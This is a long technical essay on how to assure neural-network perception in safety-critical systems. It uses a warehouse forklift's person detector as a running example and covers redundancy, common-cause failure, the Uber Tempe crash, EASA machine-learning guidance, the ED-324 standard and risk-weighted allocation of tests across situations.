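In the earlier example of the plastic curtain, encounters in an untested situation added 0.01 to the network's miss probability. If a monitor recognised nine in ten of these encounters and slowed the vehicle in time, the addition would drop to 0.001, within the limit of 0.005. But engineers would have to justify that recognition rate for situations they haven't thought of. They can test the monitor on conditions they deliberately left out of the training data, though situations they didn't anticipate may be harder to recognise.

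### A narrower operating domain

Engineers can also change the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. If gates reduced the number of people entering the forklift's path from two per hour to one every ten hours, the network could miss one person in ten, instead of one in 200, without missing more people per hour. Banning the forklift from dim aisles would remove some of the hardest demands but leave the number elsewhere much the same.

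These restrictions reduce risk only if they are enforced. If workers prop a gate open during a busy shift, it no longer keeps the demand rate down, so the operator needs a sensor on the gate or a vehicle that won't enter while the gate is open. The remaining encounters may also be harder for the network than average, for example because the only people who still enter are technicians crouching beside broken equipment. The miss probability estimated before the restrictions would then be too low.

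### A second channel and common-cause failure

If neither a conventional safety function nor a narrower domain is enough, developers can add another way of detecting people. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes such a design for an orchard robot, with several sensors, each with its own independent channel and several algorithms. It advises against using a particular neural network to detect pedestrians in laser-scanner data, partly because the network's algorithm is too similar to the one that already processes the stereo camera images.

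Similar networks can fail together even if different teams train them. Suppose two detectors have miss probabilities p₁ and p₂. If they fail independently, the probability that both miss the same person is:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂

If they don't, it is:

P(both miss) = p₁ × P(detector 2 misses, given that detector 1 has missed)

Engineers can also write the second formula with the correlation ρ between the two detectors' misses:

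P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If p₁ = p₂ = 0.01 and the detectors' errors are independent, both miss the same person in one encounter in 10,000. But suppose 2% of encounters take place in dim aisles, where each detector misses 40% of people, and each misses only 0.2% elsewhere. Each detector still misses about 1% of people overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of aisle, both miss the same person in 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0032 of encounters, or about one in 300. This is 32 times the rate given by p₁p₂, and corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between the detectors' misses.

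The two detectors can fail together without sharing any code if the same encounters are difficult for both. Training on similar data makes this more likely, because the same people and lighting conditions are missing from both sets, and the same labelling rules can teach both networks the same mistakes. TR 5469 lists ways to make channels more diverse, such as separate teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. For the forklift, a thermal camera would probably help more than a second network on the same camera because it can detect a warm body in the dark, though both cameras could still miss someone behind a pallet.

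A single cause can also make both the network and the scanner fail. The forklift meets its collision target if both fail together in no more than five of every million encounters. If dust obscures both the camera and the scanner in ten of every million, the forklift misses that target, and no improvement to the network can correct this. Keeping the lenses clean, or making the vehicle stop when either sensor detects dirt, would reduce collisions more.

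### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how much redundancy driverless freight trains would need if they relied on cameras to detect obstacles. The trains run on open lines at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The researchers allow this at most once in 10 million hours, the limit for SIL 3, reasoning that a freight-train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger-train collision.

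They assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. They conclude from published results that both neural networks and conventional image processing currently miss at least 2% of obstacles. At 2%, a single channel would fail about once every 600 hours, roughly 17,000 times too often.

The paper's basic module therefore has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, so the module normally misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the module misses 0.16% (0.04 × 0.04). At two obstacles a day, that is about 0.00013 failures per hour. The paper gives 0.00006, which doesn't match its inputs, but even this lower figure is 600 times the limit.

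The full design has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. All six channels then have to miss the same obstacle:

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour

This is almost 300 times better than SIL 3 requires. Several assumptions support it:

- Developers build the rest of the hardware and software to SIL 4, so it contains no remaining design faults.
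- If fog, snow or sand spoils the images in both channels of a module, at least one channel notices, and the train stops.
- The two channels in each module miss obstacles independently.
- The three modules also miss obstacles independently, because they have different training and different image-processing software.

The independence assumptions matter most. With two obstacles a day, the design stays within its limit only if all six channels together miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. If one obstacle in 10,000 were of a kind that none of them could recognise, perhaps a grey tarpaulin across the rails, the failure rate would be more than 80 times the limit, and adding camera modules with the same blind spot wouldn't reduce it.

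Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether the two channels within a module are independent. For each test image, they would identify the pixels essential to each channel's decision, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets are related. If they are, developers would retrain or redesign the network.

The test seems a poor substitute for counting joint misses. Two good channels should both base their decisions on the obstacle, so the pixels they rely on should overlap. Two channels could also rely on different parts of an image and both miss the same tarpaulin. But counting joint misses directly would require about 2.5 million independent obstacle images with no joint misses, which is why an indirect test is appealing.

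The miss probability of 4% is also an assumption. To check a real network, Gleirscher and colleagues propose grouping obstacle images into classes whose members the network processes alike, and drawing random test images until every class has appeared. They would then keep drawing images until any overlooked class of a given frequency would very probably have appeared. This works only if the image collection contains the obstacles the train will meet.

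Under the European railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors from imperfect training. Gleirscher and colleagues would therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. The design also makes needless stops more frequent, because any one channel can stop the train. If each of the six channels caused one needless stop every 600 hours, the train would stop needlessly about once every 100 hours.

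### A network combined with classical tracking

Cima and colleagues are more sceptical about using the components around a network to lower its assurance level. Their study, a joint project of EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, concerns a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. A neural network processes each image separately, and conventional tracking software combines its detections into flight paths. A monitor checks whether the images resemble the data the developers designed for.

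Limiting the network to single images keeps the part that is hardest to assure as small as possible. The tracker can compensate for an isolated missed detection, but standard tracking methods assume that errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated from one image to the next. As with the reflective car, a single cause can produce errors in image after image, and this is more likely where the training data was sparse. Developers who take credit for tracking must therefore show that a good average doesn't hide poor performance under some operating conditions.

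Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the tracker and the input monitor should together have a high assurance level. They would not allow developers to lower it by adding a separate system that keeps the aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds. A standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, describes such a system, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function and switches to a trusted backup when necessary. EASA does not recognise that standard as an acceptable means of compliance. The study raises four objections to relying on it in general:

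- Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task. A monitor that could tell when the network had missed an aircraft would itself have to detect aircraft.
- There may be no simple safe action. An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in more danger than before.
- Switching between the main function and the backup can cause new and unexpected behaviour.
- Even a perfect monitor only detects failures. It doesn't make the network do its job.

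These objections are persuasive for detecting aircraft but weaker for the forklift. The scanner measures distances itself, so it doesn't have to check whether the network is right, and stopping is usually safe in a warehouse. Cima and colleagues accept that a monitor and backup can be a valid solution where a suitable design exists, and they leave open whether future work could justify giving such a design some credit. It seems reasonable to give a protective layer credit if it can prevent the accident without solving the same problem as the network.

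### Human review and the Tempe crash

A person can also be a protective layer. Daedalean's work on landing guidance with the US Federal Aviation Administration shows how much difference this can make on paper. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, assigned development assurance levels, which run from A (strictest) to E, to three functions:

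| Function | Pilot flies with advice | Aircraft lands itself |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the runway | D | D |
| Guiding the landing | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

A pilot in clear daylight can see the runway and correct bad guidance. Without a pilot, undetected bad guidance could fly the aircraft into the ground, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that only an independent cross-check could make the guidance less critical. The monitor that does this cross-check also needs level A, so relying on it instead of assuring the guidance would still take considerable effort. Runway detection stays at level D because the aircraft has another way to land if it can't find the runway.

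The lower levels are justified only if the person is watching, knows when to act and has time to do so. If a remote supervisor needed two seconds to notice a worker the network had missed and press the stop button, the forklift would travel 4 metres before it began to brake. Engineers would have to measure this delay during long, uneventful shifts, since a supervisor who expects a test is likely to be unusually alert.

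In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The crash involved both an inattentive supervisor and the loss of a conventional safety function. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the safety layers that could have protected her.

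The vehicle was a modified Volvo with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which switched off whenever Uber's driving system was in control. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

Uber had also restricted its own system's braking. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator at the start of that second. If the strongest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the vehicle only gradually. This resembles the cap on the forklift's braking, except that the forklift still has a scanner that can brake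 hard.

Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movement data each time the classification changed. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

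The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time that the vehicle was moving on public roads. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works. A human safeguard can therefore weaken as the software improves.

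Volvo later simulated how its own braking system would have responded in 20 variations of the woman's movement. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the vehicle was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking, so the real system might have done worse. All 20 variations also came from one crash, so the result isn't a general success rate. But if the system would have prevented even four in five such collisions, switching it off made the driving software's errors five times as likely to end in a collision.

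The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also changed its software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can no longer avoid the collision.

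## Choosing the evidence each level requires

Because the scanner serves as a backup, the forklift's network is allowed to miss one person in 200. A run of 600 test encounters without a miss would support the claim that it stays within this limit, but only if the encounters resemble those in the warehouse, none of them influenced the training, and the vehicle carries the same network that engineers tested. Developers need evidence for these conditions too. As the level rises, they usually need more kinds of evidence, and more of each kind.

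### What more assurance consists of

| Evidence | What developers can increase by degrees | What they have either done or not done |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The number of encounters, the range of conditions, and the reasons for thinking they represent the warehouse | Writing down what the data must contain before collecting it |
| Separate test data | How much the test differs from the training: other frames, other days, other workers | Keeping every test encounter out of training |
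| Robustness analysis | The number and strength of disturbances, such as glare, blur and dust | Proving a stated property |
| Independent review | How deeply the reviewer looks | Choosing a reviewer who did not do the work |
| Explanation of outputs | How many outputs analysts examine | Giving supervisors an explanation they can act on |
| Monitoring | The share of dangerous inputs that the monitor catches | Connecting the monitor to a safe response |
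| Records | How much detail the log holds, and for how long | Logging which version of the network was running |

Developers can add more of what is in the middle column for as long as the budget allows, but much of the right-hand column has to be done at the right time. For example, nobody can restore a test set's independence after training on it, or find out which version was running during an accident if the vehicle kept no record.

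Test data is easy to contaminate. If the developers film 500 encounters and divide the frames at random between training and testing, the network is in effect tested on its training data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Dividing by encounter is stricter, and dividing by worker is stricter still, because the network then can't succeed by recognising a jacket it was trained on.

Choosing the version with the best test result can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose developers train 20 versions that each miss one person in 100, and test them all on the same 400 encounters, each with one person. Any one version has a 9% chance of missing no more than one person. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one of them does this is about 85%. The best version's result is mostly luck, because all 20 have the same underlying miss rate. Developers need one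 data set for choosing the version and a separate, unused one for the final measurement.

Explanations are probably the hardest kind of evidence to grade. A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output, might show that the detector responds to high-visibility vests and not to people. That would be useful to know, but even a hundred sensible heat maps provide very little evidence about the miss probability. Some people would still make explanation a condition of approval. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as considering "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. Taken literally, that position would exclude most deep networks, however well they performed.

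These kinds of evidence can't be combined into a single score. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, makes the same point about AI that helps engineers with their work. A deterministic check, a statistical bound and an expert's approval give different kinds of guarantee, which can't be measured on a common scale. In Tan's trial, an analysis of an aircraft wing spar, some calculated stresses were favourable but did not pass because there was too little evidence that the calculation had converged. Tan referred them to engineering judgement. Much like those stresses, the forklift supplier's figure of one miss in 10,000 is favourable but has too little evidence behind it to pass.

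### EASA's levels and objectives

EASA has worked out in some detail how to attach such evidence to levels. Its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, Issue 02 (March 2024), is guidance ahead of formal rules. It takes over the levels that aviation already uses for software and lines them up in five columns, here turned into rows:

| Aircraft software (DAL) | Air traffic software (AL) | Air traffic software (SWAL) |
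|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | – |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| – | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

The two air traffic scales come from different standards, which is why there are gaps. At each level, an objective has one of three grades. The applicant must satisfy it with independence (someone other than the person who did the work checks it), must satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it.

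EASA also adjusts the objectives by "AI level", which depends on how people and the system divide the work. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems run with little or no human intervention. The AI level is largely independent of criticality, because a system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical if a pilot has no other source of information.

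Several objectives are worded to cover every system. Applicants have to assess the safety of all AI-based systems, identify the information-security risks of each one, and carry out an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning. EASA acknowledges that some challenging objectives apply at the highest levels of criticality, and that applicants do not yet have an agreed way to meet all of them.

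The objectives for learning assurance, EASA's name for development assurance adapted to training on data, are closer to the table of evidence above. For a system like the forklift's detector, they would include these:

- Define the conditions of use and the quality the data must have, then collect data to match.
- Keep training, validation and test data separate.
- State a quantified bound on how much worse the network may do on new data, and check it against the test data.
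- Verify that small changes in the input don't upset the output anywhere in the operational design domain, and that the network copes with adverse conditions.
- Test again after converting the network for the vehicle's computer, since rounding the weights to save memory could make it miss more people.
- Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence in service, and record what is necessary to explain the network's behaviour afterwards.

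Some of this evidence is hard to gather in full. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells and checking the data in each. If the forklift's engineers described an encounter by six conditions, such as light, distance and posture, and divided each condition into five ranges, they would have 15,625 cells. With ten conditions they would have almost ten million, and the 20,000 recorded encounters could cover at most about 0.2% of them.

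*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy the objectives, because no finite test can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. That is true of a claim that the network is right on every input, but engineers can use a finite test to support a claim about a rate, such as "misses at most one person in 200", if the test encounters represent the real ones.

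### Limits on criticality, and credit for safeguards

EASA's most consequential rule is that, for now, it will accept machine learning only where no part of the component is at DAL A or B, AL 1 to 3, or SWAL 1 or 2. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of means of compliance. The rule is stricter for ground systems than for airborne ones, because DAL C is acceptable but AL 3 and SWAL 2, which share a row with it, are not.

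EASA also rules out lowering the level of any item inside the machine-learning component. Two networks used side by side would therefore not each get a lower level, although redundant parts can under ISO 26262. This seems prudent because similar networks easily fail on the same people.

Safeguards can still make up for some missing evidence. If applicants cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability, EASA lets them add "safety risk mitigation", such as a monitor that switches from the network to a conventional backup. The more critical the component, the more likely they are to need it. But such a safeguard cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment. In the forklift example, the scanner can replace some of the evidence about what the network has learned, but not the analysis of which accidents the scanner prevents. Tan reports that Bloomfield and Rushby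 similarly want the architecture to compensate for components that developers can assure only weakly.

### Rules and standards in progress

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed generic specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rulemaking task behind the proposal is based on Issue 02, according to EASA's terms of reference. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, as Unmanned Airspace reported when the three-month consultation opened. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the generic rules to the rules for particular fields of aviation.

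EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning in service. Developers would train offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. They would also have to keep their data sets independent, define measurable performance indicators and keep traceable records. Most of this belongs in the right-hand column of the evidence table. That makes sense for a regulation, because an inspector can check whether a log exists more easily than whether 20,000 images are enough.

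According to EASA's announcement, the draft guidance of June 2026, Proposed Issue 03, widens the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations with nobody present. An aviation system as autonomous as a driverless forklift would be Level 3, so the 2024 guidance would not have covered it, whatever its criticality.

Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), EASA is likely to recognise it as a means of compliance, so developers who follow it would satisfy the regulation. The new standard leaves existing software and hardware standards in place and adds a layer for data, training and model verification.

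According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, the standard's first issue covers only supervised learning that takes place before deployment, up to DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. It leaves out human factors and information security. These limits are wider than EASA's cap, so a developer of air traffic software at AL 3 could follow the standard and still have no route to approval under the 2024 guidance.

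The first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases are not due until mid-2027.

### Which conventional techniques carry over

A network also runs on a good deal of ordinary code. In the forklift, this includes the library that does the arithmetic, the code that turns the network's raw output into boxes, and the code that decides when to brake. Annex A of TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, goes through the software techniques in IEC 61508 and comments on how each applies to AI. Many comments depend on whether the technique concerns reusable code or the trained model:

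| Technique | Code around and beneath the network | The trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards | Apply | Very difficult to apply |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | Applies | Can be more difficult, and reveals less than in ordinary code |
| Tracing software requirements to system requirements | Applies | Sometimes difficult, because nobody can list every kind of pedestrian |
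| Formal verification | Possible for portions | Hardly possible for the whole system |
| Black-box and probabilistic testing | Apply | Apply, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Configuration management and impact analysis | Apply | Apply |

The techniques that carry over best treat the model as a black box or track its versions. Those that depend on reading the design mostly apply only to the code. The annex covers only Class I technology, which developers can already build under existing standards, so its favourable comments are weaker evidence about a deep network than its unfavourable ones.

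Structural coverage illustrates the problem well, because conventional standards require more of it at higher levels. Suppose the forklift's braking code contains the rule "if a person is within 4 metres and the confidence is above 0.5, slow down". One test can execute every statement, but taking the decision both ways requires two. Modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, requires three. DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adds decision coverage at B, and adds modified condition/decision coverage at A.

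Structural coverage criteria don't provide graded levels of evidence for the network itself, because its code contains hardly any decisions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. A person detector could therefore reach full coverage with one photograph of an empty aisle, without ever being tested on a person. The annex accepts structural coverage for the libraries and for the code that describes the model. It adds that the input space can be difficult to cover adequately, and the untested inputs could include some on which the detector would miss a worker.

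Proof used to be reserved for the highest assurance levels, largely because it took so much work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Language models have since greatly reduced the work needed to produce machine-checked proofs of conventional code, as Anthropic described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). That makes the restriction harder to justify. The forklift's developers could reasonably expect proofs about the braking code and the arithmetic library even if the network has a low assurance level.

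Proofs about a network's code do not cover what the network has learned. A proof that the arithmetic library never writes outside its own memory holds whether the detector is trained or has random weights. The value of a proof also depends on whether its formal statement matches the intended requirement, which Tan distinguishes from whether the checker is sound. In the Warsaw accident, the aircraft's braking software met its specification, but the specification was wrong for the landing conditions.

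Researchers have proved some properties of networks themselves. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how a tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Those networks take a few numbers, such as distance and angle, so engineers could write down what the network must do when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. The forklift's detector has no such specification, so a proof about it would have to cover a weaker property, for example that slight changes to the brightness of a particular image never make the detector miss a person it found in the original.

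### Process evidence and product evidence

Levels depend on the assumption that software fails less often if its developers follow a more rigorous process. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly questioned this in *Software Safety Arguments*, long before neural networks were an issue. IEC 61508 attaches both a failure rate and a list of techniques to each SIL, but there is little evidence that the techniques produce the rate. Such evidence is hard to get because investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, companies keep failure data to themselves, and the required rates are so low that failures rarely occur. Often nobody can tell, before or during operation, whether software has reached its level.

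Levels make a project easier to manage, although this doesn't resolve the objection. A customer can write a level into a contract, a developer can plan the work, and an inspector can check progress before the product exists.

Weaver and colleagues propose arguing from evidence about the product. For each way the software could contribute to a hazard, developers show that the failure cannot occur, that it is rare enough, or that something detects and handles it. The forklift needs all three arguments. Timing analysis might show that a box cannot arrive late, testing can show that the network rarely misses people, and the scanner handles many of the remaining cases.

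They sort the evidence by the part it plays, here with forklift examples:

- **Direct evidence** shows that the software meets the safety goal, such as the results of 20,000 test encounters.
- **Backing evidence** shows that the direct evidence is sound, for instance that competent people labelled the images and that the vehicle carries the version they tested.
- **Reinforcement evidence** supports a stricter claim than the direct evidence can on its own, such as years of service in similar warehouses.

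Developers then ask how relevant each item of evidence is, how much of the goal it covers, and how independent it is of the others. Two tests that each cover half of all encounters can still leave some untested. If one covers only the day shift and the other only the wide aisles, neither includes a narrow aisle at night. Hawkins and Kelly extended this approach in *Software Safety Assurance – What Is Sufficient?* (2009) by having developers justify the assurance throughout the argument instead of relying on a prescribed process.

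The objection is stronger for networks than for the software it was first raised against. Regulators have approved very few networks in safety-related roles, so there is almost no record to show whether, for example, EASA's objectives for DAL C lead to fewer dangerous errors than those for DAL D. The remedy is also easier to apply to networks, at least when the requirement is as modest as one miss in 200. At one in 200,000, direct evidence is mostly impractical to obtain, and nobody can show that a stricter process would make up for the missing evidence, so EASA's cap on criticality is a reasonable response.

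Process evidence is still useful for supporting test results. A network's measured miss rate is meaningless if test images leaked into the training set, and only records of how the developers handled the data can rule that out.

The same dispute has arisen over aviation's new standard, ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the standard emphasises development processes over the deployed product. The FAA would have applicants set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. Applicants would then show that the deployed system meets these requirements. The committee's slides, by contrast, describe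 the draft as performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at agreed thresholds.

The FAA has tried its approach on a real product, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at DAL D, the lowest level with any requirements, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would satisfy the existing regulations. Being only one part of a larger system did not reduce the requirements on the network. The case shows that a regulator can accept such evidence at a level where a mistake does little harm, but it is little guide to what a detector that protects lives would need.

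Car makers have moved towards assurance arguments as well. Slides from Critical Systems Labs quote ISO/PAS 8800 as saying "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on process or product that would make the residual risk of AI acceptably low. The specification instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the argument.

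In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal, since EASA's objectives include testing the trained network against its requirements. The detector tested in this warehouse would fail under either approach, regardless of its documentation. The supplier's detector is harder to judge because its direct evidence looks excellent but its backing evidence is missing. The operator could ask the supplier for its data records, which may not exist, or run 600 new encounters in the warehouse. The new test would be the better choice because the operator would control the separation of the data.

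## Directing tests and data to the situations with the most risk

Suppose the operator records 600 encounters in the warehouse just as they happen. About 540 will show someone upright and in plain view, 54 will show someone partly hidden by a rack or pallet, and six will show someone lying on the floor. Engineers can learn very little from six encounters about how well a network detects people on the floor, even if most of the danger comes from those encounters. They therefore have to decide how to divide their effort among these situations, as well as how much effort to spend on the component overall.

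### Each situation's contribution to harm

Engineers first split the operational design domain into *situations*, subsets in which they treat the network's error rate as roughly constant. For each situation they estimate its share of all demands (f), the network's miss probability (m) and the probability that every protective layer then fails (q). They also record how uncertain each estimate is. The risk equation becomes a sum:

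harm rate = demand rate × (f₁m₁q₁ + f₂m₂q₂ + …)

The table applies this to a new detector for the forklift, again with illustrative figures. Two people enter the path per hour, and one in ten fails to get out of the way.

| Situation | Share of demands | Miss probability | Scanner then fails | Strikes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 90% | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.018 |
| Partly hidden | 9% | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.18 |
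| Lying down | 1% | 0.2 | 1 in 5 | 80 |

The pooled miss probability is 0.00299, which is within the limit of 0.005. With this figure, the original equation gives 0.6 strikes per million hours. Summing over situations gives about 80, which is 80 times the tolerable rate, and over 99% of that total comes from 1% of demands. The pooled figure gives too low an estimate because the scanner's beam passes above many people on the floor, so the scanner often misses the same people as the network (a common-cause failure).

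Fixing this by retraining alone would be hard. The network would have to miss only one in 500 people on the floor, instead of one in five, and to show this, engineers would need about 1,500 encounters with such people without a miss. Adding a second scanner, mounted low, would be much simpler. If it restores the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for people on the floor, the forklift would strike someone about 0.6 times per million hours, which is within the limit, and the network would not need to change.

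This result assumes that most people lying on the floor will get out of the forklift's way, which someone inspecting a rack can do but someone who has collapsed can't. With the second scanner, the forklift stays within its limit as long as no more than one in five of these people fail to get out of the way. If none of them could move, it would hit someone about four times per million hours.

Engineers should rank situations by how much each contributes to harm, rather than by error rate. With both scanners in place, the network still misses people on the floor 20 times as often as partly hidden people, but people on the floor contribute only about twice as much to the strike rate. If the network missed half of all people standing behind a fence that the forklift can't cross, engineers wouldn't need to collect any more images of them.

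The same figures can be used to divide a fixed number of tests among the situations. A standard rule from survey sampling estimates the strike rate as precisely as possible by allocating tests in proportion to f × q × √(m(1 − m)). With one scanner, 98% of the tests should involve people lying down. With two, the split is 41% upright, 41% partly hidden and 18% lying down. The rule requires rough values of m, so engineers have to run a small pilot test in every situation first.

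Engineers should again use the upper confidence bound on the miss rate, this time calculating it separately for each situation. With both scanners, the network is allowed to miss up to 40% of people on the floor. Two misses in ten tests give an upper bound of 51%, which is too high, while 20 misses in 100 tests give about 28%, which is within the limit.

### Choosing the situations

Czarnecki and Salay (2019) made an early case for this kind of analysis in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. They argued that requirements for detecting pedestrians should depend on the driving situation, with a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each situation. They listed conditions that might matter, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden.

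Conditions need measurable boundaries, or two engineers will sort the same image differently. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, who derive conditions from hazards, divide fog into five grades by visibility in metres and lighting into ranges of lux. They then refine the boundaries with decision trees trained on simulated drives. An engineer still has to check the learned rules. In the paper's example, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the safe domain in certain light, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light if there is little rain.

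TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, ties test data to the hazard analysis with four questions:

- Is there data for every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis?
- Does the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
- Is there enough data, and is it diverse enough, for each of those situations?
- Do the results stay stable under variations that a person would consider insignificant?

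Engineers usually have to stage encounters with people lying on the ground. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes an orchard dataset for detecting people from farm vehicles, which uses a mannequin to represent falls and motionless bodies. These recordings form a separate group because a fallen person may be unable to move to safety. The group makes up about one-sixth of the apple data but only one-seventeenth of the orange data, where taller grass also hides the bodies more. A developer who pooled the data from both orchards would have a fair number of examples of fallen people but still know rather little about detecting them in the orange orchard, where it is harder.

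Engineers often don't have probabilities yet and have to use scores instead. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) gives each group of images a weight that rises with how severe a miss would be, how often the group's condition occurs, how hard it is to detect people in that condition, and the risk that users trust the system too much. A language model suggested the groups, and an engineer reviewed them. Hüger then selected the 200 highest-scoring frames from 1,000 street images. A small pedestrian-detection model missed someone in a risky condition in 98.5% of these frames, compared with 34% of 200 random frames.

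That gain comes largely from how the score was defined. A frame counted only if it belonged to one of the risky groups, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to none, so a random selection could on average have scored at most about 37%. The protocol's reporting rule is more useful because it requires engineers to say where they have little evidence. Only two of the 1,000 frames showed night scenes, so no selection method could have produced a meaningful result for night conditions.

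### CUBICS: counting successes and failures by situation

In August 2026, three researchers in Munich published a method that keeps separate statistics for each situation and makes the uncertainty explicit. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, define situations as combinations of conditions such as weather and time of day. For each one they count how often the network succeeded (r) and failed (s), then add one notional success and one notional failure:

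expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 when there is no data and shrinks towards 0 as data accumulates. It depends only on the amount of evidence, not on how well the network performed. CUBICS then combines the situations into one overall figure, weighting each by how often it is believed to occur. If the system can't tell which situation it is in, it divides the observation among the possible ones. For example, if there is an 80% probability that a failure happened in rain and a 20% probability that it happened in dry weather, the system adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry-weather count.

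Herd and colleagues first simulated a component with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, and their uncertainty was still appropriately wide for rare situations. This was a check that the method works when its assumptions hold.

They then trained a current object detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. They evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images and reported the results for people in most detail:

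| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

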